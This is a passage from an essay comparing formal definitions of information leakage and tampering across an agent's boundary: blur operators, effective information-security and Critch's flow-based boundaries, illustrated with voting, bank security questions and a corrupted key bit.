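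Most agents need to disclose something, so Guttman and Rowe extend the principle to partial disclosure. Suppose three people vote, two for yes and one for no, and the ballot box reports only the totals. An observer considers three assignments of votes to voters possible. If we take any of them and swap votes between voters, we get another of the three. A *blur operator* $f$ generalizes this. It enlarges any set $S$ of possible behaviours with those that the observer must not be able to tell apart from members of $S$, and it has three properties:

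$$S \subseteq f(S), \qquad f(f(S)) = f(S), \qquad f\Big(\bigcup_a S_a\Big) = \bigcup_a f(S_a).$$

Disclosure stays within the blur if $f$ adds nothing to the set of behaviours that the observer considers possible. If this holds at a cut, it holds for every observer beyond it. An observer further away may not know what happened at the cut, so the set they consider possible is a union of the sets for each thing that could have happened there. By the third property, if $f$ adds nothing to each of these sets, it adds nothing to their union.

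With a blur, the designer can state how much an agent's actions may reveal and check this once, at the boundary. For the announcement, this is a middle position between exfiltration, which does not count anything the agent reveals through its actions, and total secrecy, which forbids it to reveal anything.

A further theorem shows that the guarantee survives any change to the world beyond the cut that causes no new behaviour at the cut itself. This condition may be hard to meet for an agent that answers questions, because a new environment may bring new questions. The guarantee is also possibilistic, so it limits which possibilities an observer can rule out but not what the observer can learn about how likely each one is. Guttman and Rowe note that with some voting systems, the receipts voters take home can show that one arrangement of votes is more likely than another.

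### What the observer can do with a secret

Neither exfiltration nor an observer's knowledge distinguishes a harmful leak from a trivial one. Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, take an example from their dealings with a bank that asked telephone customers for their mother's maiden name. A customer who mentions her grandmother's maiden name on her blog probably does no harm, but if she mentions her mother's, a reader can get into her account. Both posts violate noninterference, and nothing about the names themselves separates the two cases.

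Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system *effectively secure* if attackers have no strategy that is certain to defeat the system's goal, which here is to keep strangers out of the account. To test whether any insecurity comes from the flow of information, they compare the system with an idealized version that merges only as many of the attacker's observations as noninterference requires. In the example, the attacker can no longer tell a blog with the mother's name from a blog without it. The system is *effectively information-secure* if it is as secure as this idealized version. They prove that there is always exactly one such version, and give an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time. They suggest that nondeducibility or another property could replace noninterference in the construction.

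This approach supports defining leakage by knowledge. A strategy must prescribe the same action in any two situations that look the same to the attacker, so the attacker can use only what it knows. Suppose the attacker has one attempt to open a safe by entering $s$. It is certain to succeed after the announcement, the side leak or the shared bit. It may fail with the masked bit, and with the mixed bit unless it remembers $e$. These results match the table's knowledge column, not its exfiltration column.

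However, the definition accepts some dangerous systems because it counts only strategies that are certain to work. If the mother's maiden name is one of two possibilities, a stranger who guesses will get in half the time, but the system still counts as effectively secure. It would still count as effectively secure if a leak raised the stranger's chance to 99 per cent. If the bank let every caller in, any leak would pass the second test, because the idealized version would be equally insecure.

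A knowledge-based definition also requires the analyst to know the attacker's goal in advance. A grandmother's maiden name, for example, is harmless to reveal only until a bank uses it as a security question. To avoid this dependence, Critch defines boundaries by mutual information and causation, without referring to anyone's particular preferences, so different agents could agree on when someone has crossed one. Critch speculates that norms of respect for boundaries tend to emerge among living systems for this reason. This independence from preferences is the best argument for the flow-based approach, and it explains why the definition names neither a secret nor an observer. The drawback is that the definition treats every bit as equally important.

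### Consent and tampering

An agent can welcome information crossing its boundary. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens first in a way that leaves Bailey's decision-making intact, and Bailey then decides to open too, information crosses both boundaries without violating Bailey's.

The measures do not reflect this difference. If a doctor could read a thought from a brain scan, the same information would leave the patient's head, and the doctor would learn the same thing, whether or not the patient had agreed. A definition of either kind can include a list of permitted releases, as some definitions for programs do, but those permissions have to be specified separately from the measure. Critch's own test is whether a crossing follows the agent's rule for making decisions, which depends on how the agent works and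 cannot be determined from the number of bits that cross.

Infiltration raises different issues because it concerns what happens to the agent. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* counts only infiltration, not exfiltration, as a boundary violation. One example is a virus that enters the body without the person noticing. As with exfiltration, the measure ignores whatever comes through the permitted channel, so talking someone into handing over their savings does not count as infiltration. A commenter on that post objects that it helps little to know that an attacker can take control of you only through your ordinary inputs.

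We can describe some tampering in terms of knowledge by swapping the roles of agent and observer. Guttman and Rowe do this for a company network whose routers should block harmful traffic from the internet. They require that someone observing events inside the network learn nothing about the harmful traffic outside. If that holds, the traffic cannot have had any visible effect inside.

But tampering can also leave no trace. Suppose an agent holds a random key bit $k$ that it needs to open its files, and the environment replaces it with $k \oplus e$, which breaks the key if $e$ is 1. The new bit is as random as the old one, so the agent's state is compatible with either value of $e$, and a knowledge-based test does not detect the change. Infiltration is 1 bit, because the formula compares the new bit with the old one, even though the agent no longer remembers the old one.

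This case is the reverse of the mixed bit, and here conditioning on a forgotten value gives the right answer. Nobody can use information that leaves an agent if nobody outside can reconstruct it, but the damage from altering an agent does not depend on whether anyone can tell. An observer's knowledge is therefore the better basis for defining leaks out of an agent, provided the analyst also states what the agent may reveal. For interference with an agent, a measure of influence such as infiltration is better.
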